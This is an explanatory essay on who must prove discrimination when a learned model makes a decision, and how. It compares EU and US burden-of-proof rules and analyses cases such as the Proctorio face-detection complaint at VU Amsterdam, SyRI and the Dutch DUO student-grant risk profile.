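# Can a deployer ever prove that a learned model did not use a protected trait?

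## Who must prove what when discrimination is alleged

Anti-discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords, schools and others from basing certain decisions on race, sex, age, disability and other protected traits. Many of these organisations now make or prepare their decisions with learned models, which are programs that derive rules from records of past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. The law covers these decisions too, but the evidence is different. A manager can testify about why she turned somebody down, and a court can disbelieve her. A learned model computes a score from numerical weights, sometimes billions of them, that no witness can read out as reasons.

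Suppose a bank that scores applicants with a learned model refuses a woman a loan within seconds. Her income is steady, a male colleague with similar finances got a loan from the same bank, and she suspects that the model marked her down for being a woman. She cannot see the model's inputs, its weights or other applicants' results. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model, and the developer that built it may be another company. The bank may not know the reason for her score either. If neither side can be certain, her complaint depends on who has to prove what, and how convincingly. The rules on this differ between European and American law.

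### The European rule

EU law divides the burden of proof between the two sides. A complainant must establish "facts from which it may be presumed that there has been" discrimination. If she does, the respondent must prove that it did not breach the principle of equal treatment. Article 8 of *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) sets this rule for discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in employment, education, housing and the supply of goods and services. Article 19 of *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) repeats it word for word for sex discrimination at work. A 2004 directive applies the same rule to sex discrimination in goods and services, including bank loans.

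A court works in two stages, as the legal scholar Julie Ringelheim (2019) explains in *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*. It first asks whether the complainant's facts raise a presumption of discrimination, a provisional finding that the respondent must answer. If they do, it asks whether the respondent's evidence defeats, or rebuts, that presumption. A respondent that fails to rebut it loses, even if nobody has shown directly what caused the decision.

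The complainant faces a low threshold at the first stage. In *McCarthy v. Cork City Council* (2008), the Irish Labour Court held that discrimination need not be the most likely explanation of the facts, only one that a court could reasonably infer from them. But the complainant has to prove those facts, and in most member states it is not enough to show that she is a woman and was refused. The Belgian Constitutional Court requires facts that seem to point to an unlawful motive, and Irish courts want evidence linking the treatment to the trait. Under the text of Hungary's statute, a complainant need only show a disadvantage and a protected trait, but Hungary's Supreme Court has interpreted it to require a causal link as well. Irish law makes an exception when a pregnant woman is dismissed, because the pregnancy and the dismissal are together enough to shift the burden.

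The colleague's success gives the loan applicant some evidence. Statistics on the bank's other customers would help more, and the 2000 directive expressly allows national rules to accept statistical evidence of indirect discrimination, but she does not have those statistics. Ringelheim says the rule exists because discrimination often leaves no material trace, and the accused party usually holds any documents that do exist.

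National courts do not always apply the rule as written. In a French case of 2016, an employer had dismissed a woman after repeated sick leave, falsely claiming that her absences had forced it to hire a replacement. In Ringelheim's view, the false claim should have been enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, but the Court of Cassation still demanded further evidence connecting the dismissal to her illness. The directives also leave gaps. By default, the rule does not extend to criminal procedures, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. Member states may, however, adopt rules that favour complainants more.

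### Danfoss and the opaque pay system

The European rule grew out of a dispute about a pay system whose workings employees could not see. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid individual supplements on top of basic wages, calculated partly from an employee's "mobility", training and length of service. A union brought a case for two female employees before a Danish industrial arbitration board. The union showed that the average man in their wage groups earned more than the average woman, but it could not show why, because the scheme kept individual women from knowing what accounted for the difference between their pay and a male colleague's.

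The board referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in October 1989. According to the official summary, reproduced in *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a digest by Úřad vlády ČR, the office of the Czech government, the employer must prove that its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and the worker establishes, across a relatively large number of employees, that women earn less on average than men. The Court reasoned that asking more of the worker would leave her without effective legal protection. It drew on an earlier judgment against France, in which it had condemned an opaque recruitment system because national courts could not supervise it.

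In *Enderby* (1993) the Court extended the rule to any case where the evidence raises a presumption of unequal pay. A 1997 directive wrote the rule into legislation for sex discrimination, and directives in 2000, 2004 and 2006 broadened it.

Danfoss is a close parallel to the case of a learned model, but it is less help to a lone loan applicant. Opacity alone did not shift the burden of proof in Danfoss, because the union also had average pay figures. A lone borrower has only her own refusal and perhaps one colleague to compare herself with. A works council, regulator or campaigning group that can gather a few hundred results is in a position much closer to the union's.

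The Court also considered each pay criterion separately. If "mobility" meant willingness to work variable hours in varying places, the employer could justify it by showing that such adaptability mattered for the employee's specific tasks. If it meant the quality of the work, the employer could not justify it, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work should generally be worse. By this reasoning, if a measure of quality, such as a model's merit score, systematically rates women lower, that is evidence against the measure. Training needed the same task-related justification, but length of service needed none, because experience comes with it.

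### What the respondent has to show

The rebuttal required depends on the kind of discrimination alleged. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected trait. To rebut it, the respondent has to show that the treatment was not based on the trait. Dutch practice applies this test strictly and requires that the trait played no part at all. A bank that had nine good reasons for a refusal but also gave slight weight to ethnic origin would fail the test.

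Such a bank also cannot rebut the alleged breach by showing that ethnic origin is a good predictor of default, because that only explains why it used the trait. The 2000 directive allows differences of treatment based on race only within narrow limits, such as a genuine and determining occupational requirement or measures that compensate for disadvantage.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The respondent can show that the disadvantage does not exist, or it can justify the practice as an appropriate and necessary means of achieving a legitimate aim. Beale, in a paper for the Academy of European Law, notes that the employer often holds the evidence of group disadvantage and may even have to collect it. Beale adds that whoever asserts a justification must bear the burden of proving it.

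A deployer needs to know more about its own model to rebut a charge of direct discrimination than to answer one of indirect discrimination. To justify a lending score against the indirect charge, a bank needs figures on who gets loans, evidence that the score predicts repayment, and evidence that the bank could not achieve the same aim with less harm to women. It can gather all of this without examining the model's internal workings. To rebut a charge of direct discrimination, which the law treats more strictly, the bank has to say something about what caused the score, and that is harder when the model is opaque.

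### Why the tests resist automation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that European law is deliberately too imprecise for a developer to write its rules into software and certify every model before use. A judge has to decide who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the harm is and which statistics are admissible. These are normative or political choices that judges make case by case, in light of each member state's legal and political background. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as an advantage, though they warn that it can turn into "runaway subjectivity" if the people who design a system may also pick the fairness measure that makes it look good.

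They also worry that discrimination by a model is harder to detect. A prejudiced manager may reveal his bias in an interview, and victims of discrimination have relied on such signals to know that they had a case. A model gives no such signals, and it can sort people into groups that do not match any familiar category, so those it disadvantages may never find out.

What they propose is a common form of statistical evidence, called conditional demographic disparity. The measure compares a group's share among the people refused with its share among the people accepted, and does so separately for people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose a bank has 800 applicants, 300 of them women:

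| | Women refused | Men refused | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low existing debt | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| High existing debt | 120 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| All applicants | 140 | 140 | 160 | 360 |

Overall, women make up 50% of those refused and 31% of those accepted, a disparity of 19 percentage points. The disparity disappears when people with similar debt are compared, since women make up 20% of both the refused and the accepted in the low-debt group, and 67% of both in the high-debt group.

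The bank may have answered the allegation if debt is a fair measure of ability to repay. But if women in this market owe more because earlier lenders charged them more, sorting applicants by debt hides the disadvantage that the court is looking for. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and the judge has to decide which one applies. Wachter and colleagues want consistent procedures for assessing evidence but leave its interpretation to the courts.

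### The American rules

US law draws a similar line between two kinds of discrimination and places the burdens differently. In employment the main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Disparate treatment, the nearest equivalent of direct discrimination, means intentionally treating somebody worse because of a protected trait. Where the evidence is circumstantial, courts usually follow a three-step framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restates:

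1. The plaintiff produces enough evidence to support an inference of discriminatory motive. She might show that she was qualified for an open position and that the employer rejected her in suspicious circumstances. For most plaintiffs this is "not onerous".
2. The employer must "articulate some legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason" for the rejection.
3. The plaintiff gets a fair opportunity to show that the stated reason was a pretext.

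This resembles the European sequence, but the middle step is much lighter because the employer must produce a reason without having to prove that it was the true one. *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) held that the plaintiff always bears the burden of persuading the court that the discrimination was intentional, and the Supreme Court quoted that holding in *Ames*. An employer whose model ranked a candidate low can offer the ranking, or the qualifications it supposedly reflects, as its reason. The candidate then has to discredit a ranking she cannot inspect. If the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, she loses, whereas in Europe the employer would lose if she had raised the presumption of discrimination.

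Disparate impact, the nearest equivalent of indirect discrimination, is the part of Title VII where a burden of persuasion shifts to the employer. Under the 1991 amendments, a plaintiff must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a practice that would serve the employer's purpose with a smaller disparity, if the employer refuses to adopt it. These rules apply to employment. Lending has its own statute, whose regulations changed in 2026.

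The Supreme Court left both Title VII burdens in place through 2025 and 2026, though neither looks entirely secure. *Ames* concerned a heterosexual woman who said that her employer had passed her over for gay colleagues. The Court unanimously struck down a rule, used by several appeals courts, that made members of majority groups produce extra evidence at the opening step, but it left the rest of the *McDonnell Douglas* framework alone. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately to criticise frameworks that judges invent, and litigants then challenged this framework. The Court declined one challenge without comment in January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation*, 2026), another over the framework's "continued viability" that spring (Mealey's, *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI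 Bias, More*, 2026), and one more in the autumn (Law360, *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*).

The Trump administration wants to eliminate the theory of disparate impact, and the federal agency that enforces Title VII is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on unintentional discrimination in hiring, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Withdrawing the guidelines would not amend the statute. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). It is not a Title VII case, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that it could affect employment law.

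The Maryland dispute shows how much depends on the choice of comparison. After the school district changed its admissions policy, the share of Asian American students fell. The lower courts dismissed the parents' suit because Asian American students were still not underrepresented relative to the applicant pool. The justices will decide whether people who say a race-neutral policy targeted them must show disproportionate harm at all to prove intent.

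### Four things "did not use the trait" can mean

Whichever side carries the burden, somebody has to say what "the model did not use sex" means. The phrase covers at least four claims:

- **Sex was not an input.** No field in the data that the model received recorded it.
- **No proxy stood in for it.** A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about the trait. A first name is an obvious proxy for sex; a year of card payments may be a better one.
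- **The model did not encode it.** On the way from inputs to score, a model computes intermediate numbers, its internal state. Encoding means that somebody could read the trait off those numbers, whether or not the score depends on it.
- **Changing it would not change the output.** The same application from a man would have received the same score. A comparison of two cases that differ only in the trait, or in a signal of it, is a counterfactual test.

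In the loan applicant's case, some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose she works 24 hours a week, has been a customer for eight years and scored 580 where the bank requires 600.

Suppose first that the bank deleted sex from its data, and that the model deducts 40 points from anybody who works fewer than 30 hours a week. If women work part-time more often than men, working hours still carry information about sex, and this applicant was refused the loan because of them. The result of the counterfactual test depends on what the tester changes. Her score stays at 580 if the tester changes only "Ms" to "Mr" on the form, but rises to 620 if the tester also changes her working hours, on the theory that as a man she would probably have had a full-time job. Nothing inside the model determines which comparison is right.

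If the bank keeps sex as an input but the model uses it only for customers with less than two years of history, the claim that sex was not an input is false. But this applicant has eight years of history, so changing her recorded sex would not change her score. For a newer customer, the same change might alter the decision. A counterfactual result for one person is therefore evidence about that person, but provides little evidence about the model as a whole.

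A model can also encode a trait without using it. Suppose a neural network scores applicants from their card payments. An analyst trains a small second program on the network's internal state, and it predicts an applicant's sex correctly nine times in ten. The network encodes sex, but its last step may ignore that information, in which case removing it would change nobody's score. If the second program had failed, the network might still have encoded sex in a way that a better program could detect.

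The claim that a model uses no proxies for a protected trait causes a deployer the most trouble, because taken literally it is almost never true. Income, occupation, postcode and spending all differ somewhat between men and women. At best, a bank can argue about how much information an input carries about sex and how much the score depends on that input. Proxy tests try to measure both.

European law does not use any one of the four claims as its definition. The words "on grounds of" in the definition of direct discrimination come closest to the counterfactual claim, because they refer to a cause. But the 2006 directive also counts any less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave as discrimination. That provision would clearly cover an employer's model that had no field for sex but deducted points for months of maternity leave. The 40-point deduction for part-time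 work is more naturally a case of indirect discrimination. The bank would have to justify the deduction, and showing that it had deleted the field would not be enough.

### Proof in court and proof in mathematics

Courts do not require certainty. In the British and Irish rulings that Ringelheim cites, complainants must prove their primary facts on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the facts are more likely than not to be true. The directives prescribe no numerical standard and leave the assessment of facts to national law. A civil court must also reach a decision on the evidence it has, so the burden of proof determines who loses when that evidence is inconclusive.

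A mathematical proof must hold in every case it covers. Suppose a bank's model takes 30 yes-or-no answers along with the applicant's sex. To prove mathematically that sex never changes the decision, the bank has to cover all 2³⁰ possible sets of answers, a little over a billion, either by checking each one or by an argument from the model's structure. Testing a sample supports a weaker claim. If the bank draws 3,000 past applicants at random, switches the recorded sex of each and finds that no decision changes, it can say with 95% confidence that a switch would alter at most about one decision in a thousand among similar applicants. (If the true rate were one in a thousand, 3,000 switches would produce no change only about 5% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) A court might well find this test result persuasive, though it doesn't prove mathematically that sex never changes a decision.

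Mathematical proof is therefore the more demanding standard, but what it proves can be less useful. Once the bank has deleted the field for sex, it can prove that its score does not vary with that field, because the score is calculated without it. The proof holds for a billion possible applicants, but the score still includes the same deduction for working part-time.

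## The exam-proctoring case at VU Amsterdam: explaining one person's result

In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found grounds to presume that an exam-monitoring program had discriminated against Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam. Ten months later it decided that the program had not. The Institute's opinions are non-binding, and it cannot impose fines or award damages (Erasmus Magazine, *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute*, 2022). The case is still useful because VU, the deployer, first failed to rebut the presumption that a learned model had discriminated and then succeeded.

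The program's input was a webcam picture, which shows skin colour, so VU could not have defended itself by deleting a field for race. The dispute was about the counterfactual claim, namely whether the program would have found the same face in the same room if the skin had been lighter. Nobody could rerun Pocornie's exams with lighter skin, so both sides argued from indirect evidence.

### "Face not found"

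VU held most of its exams online in 2020/21 because of the pandemic and used software from the company Proctorio to prevent cheating. Students had to pass several checks before they could see the questions. In one of them, a face detection algorithm assessed whether the webcam picture contained a face. (Face recognition, the term in some press reports, is the different task of working out whose face it is.)

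Pocornie complained that the program often failed to detect her and displayed "face not found" or "room too dark". It also shut her out during an exam several times, and she had to log in again. According to WIRED's *This Student Is Taking On 'Biased' Exam Software* (2023), the only remedy she found was to shine an Ikea floor lamp in her face. She did this at her first exam in September 2020 and at the nine that followed, and kept the lamp on because she was afraid that the program would eject her. She took the lamp to her hearing at the Institute in October 2022.

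VU denied that the software discriminated. It had asked Proctorio, which said nothing was wrong and cited outside research. VU had also checked its logs, which recorded how long Pocornie took to log in and how often she had to restart. It blamed an unstable internet connection and argued that she had not had exceptional trouble compared with other students.

### A presumption built on general research

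The Institute explained its interim opinion in a press release, which PONT Data&Privacy republished as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, and the EU's Court of Justice allows a person in that position to support a presumption with more general data. Here, the data came from academic research showing that face detection generally performs worse on people with darker skin. Both sides also agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. The Institute considered this enough to shift the burden of proof to the university.

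Pocornie needed less evidence than the union in the Danfoss case, which had average pay figures from the employer's own workforce. She had no error rates for Proctorio and no data on other VU students, so she relied on research into other companies' software. That makes the route attractive for a lone complainant, but it works only where researchers have already studied the type of system, as they have for years with face analysis. WIRED mentions a 2019 audit, copublished by the researcher Deborah Raji, in which some commercial face-recognition products were up to 30 percent worse at recognising darker-skinned women than white men. A customer who suspects one bank's in-house credit model of discrimination is unlikely to find comparable research.

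VU had offered two pieces of evidence, and the Institute found both inadequate. It could not inspect the outside research, which was not public. The education minister had already told a member of parliament in a written exchange that VU was relying on a confidential study by the vendor (Van der Laan and Dijkgraaf, *Vragen van het lid Van der Laan*, 2022). Proctorio writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that it makes its audit reports available to "current and prospective partners", so a customer may be able to read an audit that a complainant cannot. Unless the Institute can read it too, the audit adds little to the vendor's own denial.

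The logs were incomplete. VU claimed that Pocornie's trouble was not exceptional, but it had not sufficiently compared her with other students. Erasmus Magazine reported that VU gave no average login time for them, and without one it is impossible to tell whether a 90-second login, for example, is slow. The Institute gave VU ten weeks to produce better evidence.

### The university's second answer

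VU submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. On 17 October 2023 the Institute accepted VU's defence in opinion 2023-111. It found that Pocornie had not had more problems than other students, and that her skin colour had not caused the problems she had. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes causes such as "a poor internet connection or wearing glasses" as the explanation for one slow verification and a restart during the exam.

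Proctorio has published some of the log figures, which it attributes to VU's investigation. According to Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie entered 15 exams, all but one of them in a minute or less. The exception took two minutes. Proctorio says that a live support chat opens automatically when a student fails the webcam test, and that in the chat from this login Pocornie herself identified her glasses as the obstacle. She passed after adjusting or removing them. There were no transcripts for her other exams, so the company concludes that she never needed more than two attempts at those. (Its count of 15 exams does not match the ten in WIRED's account.)

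If Proctorio describes the chat correctly, it is good evidence about that one login. It dates from the exam itself, before VU had a complaint to defend against, and it records a change that worked. The login times are weaker evidence because Pocornie says she used the lamp at every exam. If she did, her quick logins show that the program could find her face under a bright light, but not that it could have done so in the ordinary light in which, she says, her white fellow students took their exams.

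The Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch group that supported Pocornie, asked the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom to analyse the professor's report. Bits of Freedom argued that the report did not prove that the software was free of discrimination. Its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) gives this conclusion without the statistical argument behind it, so the update is limited evidence. Bits of Freedom also objected that the Institute examined only Pocornie's case, not how the software performed in general.

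That objection has some merit because of the kind of discrimination at issue. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a legal analysis, reads the interim opinion as finding provisional evidence of indirect discrimination. That charge and the research behind the presumption concerned a group, but VU's successful answer was about one student. The Institute acknowledged that it was "entirely possible" that Proctorio or similar software could discriminate in a different situation, according to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023).

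*Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies* criticizes the Institute more harshly, accusing it of believing tech companies over Black women. This overlooks the interim opinion, in which the Institute refused to rely on Proctorio's unpublished research. But the Institute did not fault VU for failing to have the software screened for discrimination before the exams, because the university had been under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on Proctorio's information, according to Ad Valvas' *'VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint'*. A deployer could therefore win without having tested the system on dark-skinned users before using it.

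VU did lose on one point, its seven-month delay in dealing with Pocornie's complaint. Ad Valvas, an independent news outlet covering the university, reports that the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised, promised to review its complaint procedures and said it would reconsider whether and how to hold remote exams.

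### Tests of the detector itself

Six days before the final opinion, a test of the kind that Bits of Freedom wanted the Institute to consider became public. The broadcaster RTL Nieuws had tested Proctorio's face detection itself after the company refused to show it the audit. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that the software worked significantly less well on black faces. Lucas Noldus of Radboud University, one of three academics who reviewed the findings for RTL, said that black faces were "detected the worst of all ethnicities". PONT's report doesn't give the number of images or the error rates, so it supports a claim about the direction of the disparity but not about its size.

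In 2021 a student researcher tested the face detection models that Proctorio used, running them on nearly 11,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of faces that researchers use to check such models for bias. The models missed 57% of the Black faces, according to VICE's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*.

Proctorio rejects both tests because of the images they used. It told RTL that none of the pictures came from a webcam and that the data set was "completely unrealistic". It says FairFace includes children, cartoons, photos of photos, replaced backgrounds, partial side views and people hiding their faces, none of which resembles a student sitting an exam.

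The odd pictures in the test are a good reason not to read 57% as the share of Black students whom the software would have turned away. Such pictures make any detector fail more often, and a student at a desk can move, turn on a light and try again. They explain less well why black faces did worst. They could produce that result alone only if they were more common among the black faces, or harder to detect there for some reason other than skin colour. A real difference on difficult pictures could also shrink to almost nothing on clear webcam images. Proctorio's statement that detection depends on lighting for all users "no matter their skin color" doesn't settle the matter, because a detector could still need more light for darker skin. The most useful figure would be the failure rate by skin colour in real exam logins.

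Virginia Dignum, another academic RTL consulted, said that the research "confirms the student's point" that black people have a harder time with the software. The research would support the student's general point if the images were suitable, but it could not show why a particular login of hers had failed.

### How a group can fare worse while one failure has another cause

Suppose that a face detector fails in 6% of logins by dark-skinned students and 2% of logins by light-skinned students. If each group logs in 1,000 times, there are 60 failures in the first group and 20 in the second. With a detector that worked as well on dark skin as on light skin, about 20 of the 60 would have happened anyway. The disparity accounts for the other 40, so the share of the first group's failures attributable to it is

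(6 − 2) / 6 = 2/3.

The system fails three times as often for dark-skinned students as for other students, so the disparity accounts for two thirds of their failures and the other third have another cause. If the rates were 3% and 2%, the disparity would account for only a third, and most individual failures would have another cause even though the group was still at a disadvantage. The disparity is more likely than not to have caused a failure picked at random from the group only if the group's failure rate is more than double that of other students.

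The calculation depends on three assumptions. First, the groups must be alike in everything else that affects a login. If the dark-skinned students had worse internet connections, the connections would explain some of the 40 extra failures. Second, the rates must come from logins like the one in dispute. Proctorio objected to still photographs on this ground. Third, no student may have passed because of the disparity. If 5 of the 20 students who would have failed with an equally good detector passed with the actual one, perhaps because bright light washes out pale faces more easily, then only 15 of the 60 failures would have happened anyway. The disparity would account for the other 45, or three quarters. Two thirds is therefore a minimum if the groups are otherwise comparable.

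Evidence about one person changes the calculation, because the relevant failure rates become those of people in her situation. Suppose that somebody has recorded which students lost their connection and which wore glasses, and that both were equally common in the two groups:

| Circumstances of the failed login | Dark-skinned students | Light-skinned students | Share attributable to the disparity |
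|---|---|---|---|
| Connection dropped | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Glasses, connection stable | 30 | 6 | 80% |
| No glasses, connection stable | 20 | 4 | 80% |
| All failures | 60 | 20 | 67% |

In this example, a dropped connection defeats the individual claim because it stops students in both groups equally often. Glasses strengthen the claim by raising the share from 67% to 80%. Taking them off might have prevented all 30 failures in that row, but a detector that worked equally well on dark skin would have prevented 24 of them. Most of those failures had two causes, and removing either would have been enough.

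Of the two explanations the Institute accepted, the poor connection is stronger than the glasses. A poor connection can interrupt an exam whatever the student looks like. But a face detector is supposed to work on people who wear glasses, and one that handles glasses worse on dark skin would still put dark-skinned students at a disadvantage. To rule that out, VU would need to know how often light-skinned students with glasses failed the same check. Neither Times Higher Education nor Ad Valvas reports such a comparison.

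Pocornie's own logins could not show whether the software worked equally well for everyone either. Suppose every login has the same chance of failing, independently of the others. A student with a 6% failure rate has a 38% chance of exactly one failure in 15 logins, and a student with a 2% rate has a 23% chance. A record like the one Proctorio published is consistent with both rates, though it fits the higher one slightly better. To tell the two rates apart, VU would need many students' logins and some record of their skin colour.

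The outcome can therefore depend on who brings the case. A student seeking a finding about her own exams loses if the university proves that hers was one of the failures that would have happened anyway. If national law allows an organisation to challenge the check itself, the organisation could rely on the rates of 6% and 2%, and the university would have to show that those rates were wrong or justify using the software.

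### Near-identical CVs and a human recruiter

In July 2026, the Institute considered another individual result, this time a decision made by a person. In opinion 2026-99, on a complaint against the online supermarket Picnic, nearly identical CVs raised a presumption that the recruiter had discriminated. Documented reasons for the recruiter's decision then rebutted that presumption.

The CVs were more specific evidence than Pocornie had. They concerned the accused recruiter and were so similar that differences in qualifications could explain little of any difference in treatment. Researchers test models the same way, by changing the name on a CV. Research on face detection in general, however, could not show how Proctorio's detector had treated Pocornie.

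The rebuttals differed too. A recruiter can write down why one candidate went through and another did not, and the Institute can compare those notes with the CVs. A face detector records only whether it found a face, not why. The closest thing VU had to such notes was the support chat about the glasses, where the explanation came from people, not the model.

Documented reasons can have the same weakness as the glasses. Suppose a recruiter notes that a candidate lacked warehouse experience. The note may be accurate, but the recruiter may have overlooked the same gap in someone from another ethnic group. To find out, the Institute would have to look at what happened to the other applicants without warehouse experience.

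## Dutch fraud-risk profiles: unexplained selection and proxy variables

A Dutch welfare claimant received home visits because a risk model had flagged his address. The model was part of GALOP II, a project that selected addresses in certain areas to investigate for possible benefit fraud. The claimant argued that the authorities had selected him on discriminatory grounds. The Dutch Administrative High Court could not tell whether they had, because nobody could show how the system chose addresses. It concluded that his suspicion could not be refuted and that the visits were therefore unlawful.

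The deployer in this case lost because it had no explanation, whereas VU Amsterdam could argue from login records. The court did not need statistics like the average pay figures in Danfoss. Part of the reason is that the deployer was a public authority entering people's homes. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and the home, so the authority, unlike a bank that refuses a loan, had to justify its actions from the start. The court required risk profiles to be transparent and non-arbitrary as well as non-discriminatory.

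The High Court relied on a February 2020 judgment of the District Court of The Hague about SyRI (System Risk Indication). SyRI linked government data from many sources and produced reports on people who seemed worth investigating for welfare fraud. Civil society organisations and two citizens challenged the SyRI legislation. The District Court noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods with many poor and vulnerable residents, and it saw a risk that SyRI would make links based on low income or an immigration background. The court could not assess whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. *Komt een fraude-opsporingssysteem bij de rechter*, a Dutch case note, describes the same lack of transparency about the risk model, the indicators and the method of analysis.

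The District Court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it lacked sufficient safeguards. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated. In GALOP II, a court applied the same reasoning to one man's case and found the investigation itself unlawful because the selection had not been explained.

Private companies can lose in a similar way. In December 2020 a court in Bologna considered how Deliveroo ranked its riders for access to work sessions. The ranking penalised late cancellations and missed sessions whatever the reason, including strikes. Deliveroo did not explain how its algorithm calculated the ranking, so it could not rebut the presumption of indirect discrimination. But this court had more evidence than the one in GALOP II, because the cancellation rule was known.

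### A vendor's trade secret

A deployer may be unable to explain a model because the vendor will not disclose how it works. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the police had scanned faces in public places and compared them with a watchlist. The software's manufacturer would not disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales found the refusal understandable but held that it did not excuse the police's own failure to check for bias.

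The ruling rests on the duty of British public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police breached this duty because they never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. The police had figures on the people the software flagged but had deleted the data on everyone else. Without knowing how many women or Black people had walked past the cameras, they could not calculate an error rate for either group. An officer reviewed each match before anyone acted on it, but this was not enough to meet the duty.

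This duty is stricter than the standard in the Dutch opinion on Proctorio, which did not fault VU for failing to screen the software in advance. A deployer can still meet it without proving the absence of bias, since the police only had to make a reasonable effort to find out whether there was bias.

### Three inputs and a list of names

Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, worth about €200 a month more. Between 2012 and 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a risk profile to find students who claimed the larger grant while living at home. The profile was simple enough for anyone to understand, and it scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025). People wrote its rules, so it was not a learned model, but the same tests apply to both.

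The profile had three inputs: type of education, age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Vocational students, younger students and students living close to their parents got more points. Scores ran from 0 to 180, and DUO sorted them into bands. A score of 60 to 79 was "high" risk, and 80 or more was "very high". Students whose distance was unknown went into a separate band. The profile held no data on ethnicity, nationality or place of birth.

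A DUO employee then went down the list for each region in order of score and selected students by hand for a check. Following written instructions, the employee excluded student houses and care institutions, and treated registration with relatives as a reason for a visit. The employee also considered distance to the parents, which the score already included. DutchNews.nl (2024) gives the example of a student living with a brother or an aunt, whom DUO considered a potential risk even though the student was legally entitled to the grant.

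Suspicion arose from the cases of 376 students whom lawyers had defended against DUO. The lawyers told journalists that 367 of them had a migration background, according to the first report on the checks by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. That figure is alarming, but it covers only students who found a lawyer, not everyone DUO selected. The journalists published in June 2023, and the education minister stopped the use of the profile.

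### What the auditors could measure

DUO did not know its students' origins, and EU data protection law restricts the collection of ethnic data. The consultancy PwC, which investigated for the ministry, therefore used migration statistics by postcode. It concluded that no one could establish with full certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally. This finding is close to the reasoning in GALOP II, since it describes something that DUO could not show. DutchNews.nl reports that PwC's overall conclusion was indirect discrimination.

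The national statistics office had better data on students' origins, which it matched with DUO's records. It released only group counts, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses these counts to follow the students through each step. It counts a student as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Such students made up 22% of the 248,650 recipients in 2014 and 63% of the 2,810 who got a home visit.

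The table compares these students with students of Dutch origin. A value of 2.0 means that an outcome was twice as likely for these students.

| Step | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile labels the student high or very high risk | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Employee selects the student for a check | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| Selection among students labelled high risk | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Selection among students labelled low risk | 1.8 | 4.2 |
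| Home visit that finds no misuse | 3.0 | not stated |

In 2014 the profile doubled the chance of a high-risk label, and manual selection widened the gap much further. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. It suggests that the instructions, such as the exemption for student houses, may be a cause, but it did not investigate how manual selection widened the disparity.

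An auditor who tested only the profile, and only in 2019, would have cleared it, because the 0.9 in the table is an average over two groups that the profile treated very differently. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented in the high bands. Students who had themselves migrated from outside Europe often had parents whose address DUO did not know, so the profile put these students in the "unknown" band, which lowered the average.

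In 2014, DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European migration background and about 17% of its visits to all other students (rates calculated from the addendum's counts). DUO might have cited this difference as a reason to visit the first group more often. Algorithm Audit declines to draw any conclusion about which group misused the grant more, because the students visited were not a random sample of either group and nobody could examine whether the visits themselves were biased. DUO had also drawn random samples in 2014 and 2017, but these were too small to show whether misuse differed by origin.

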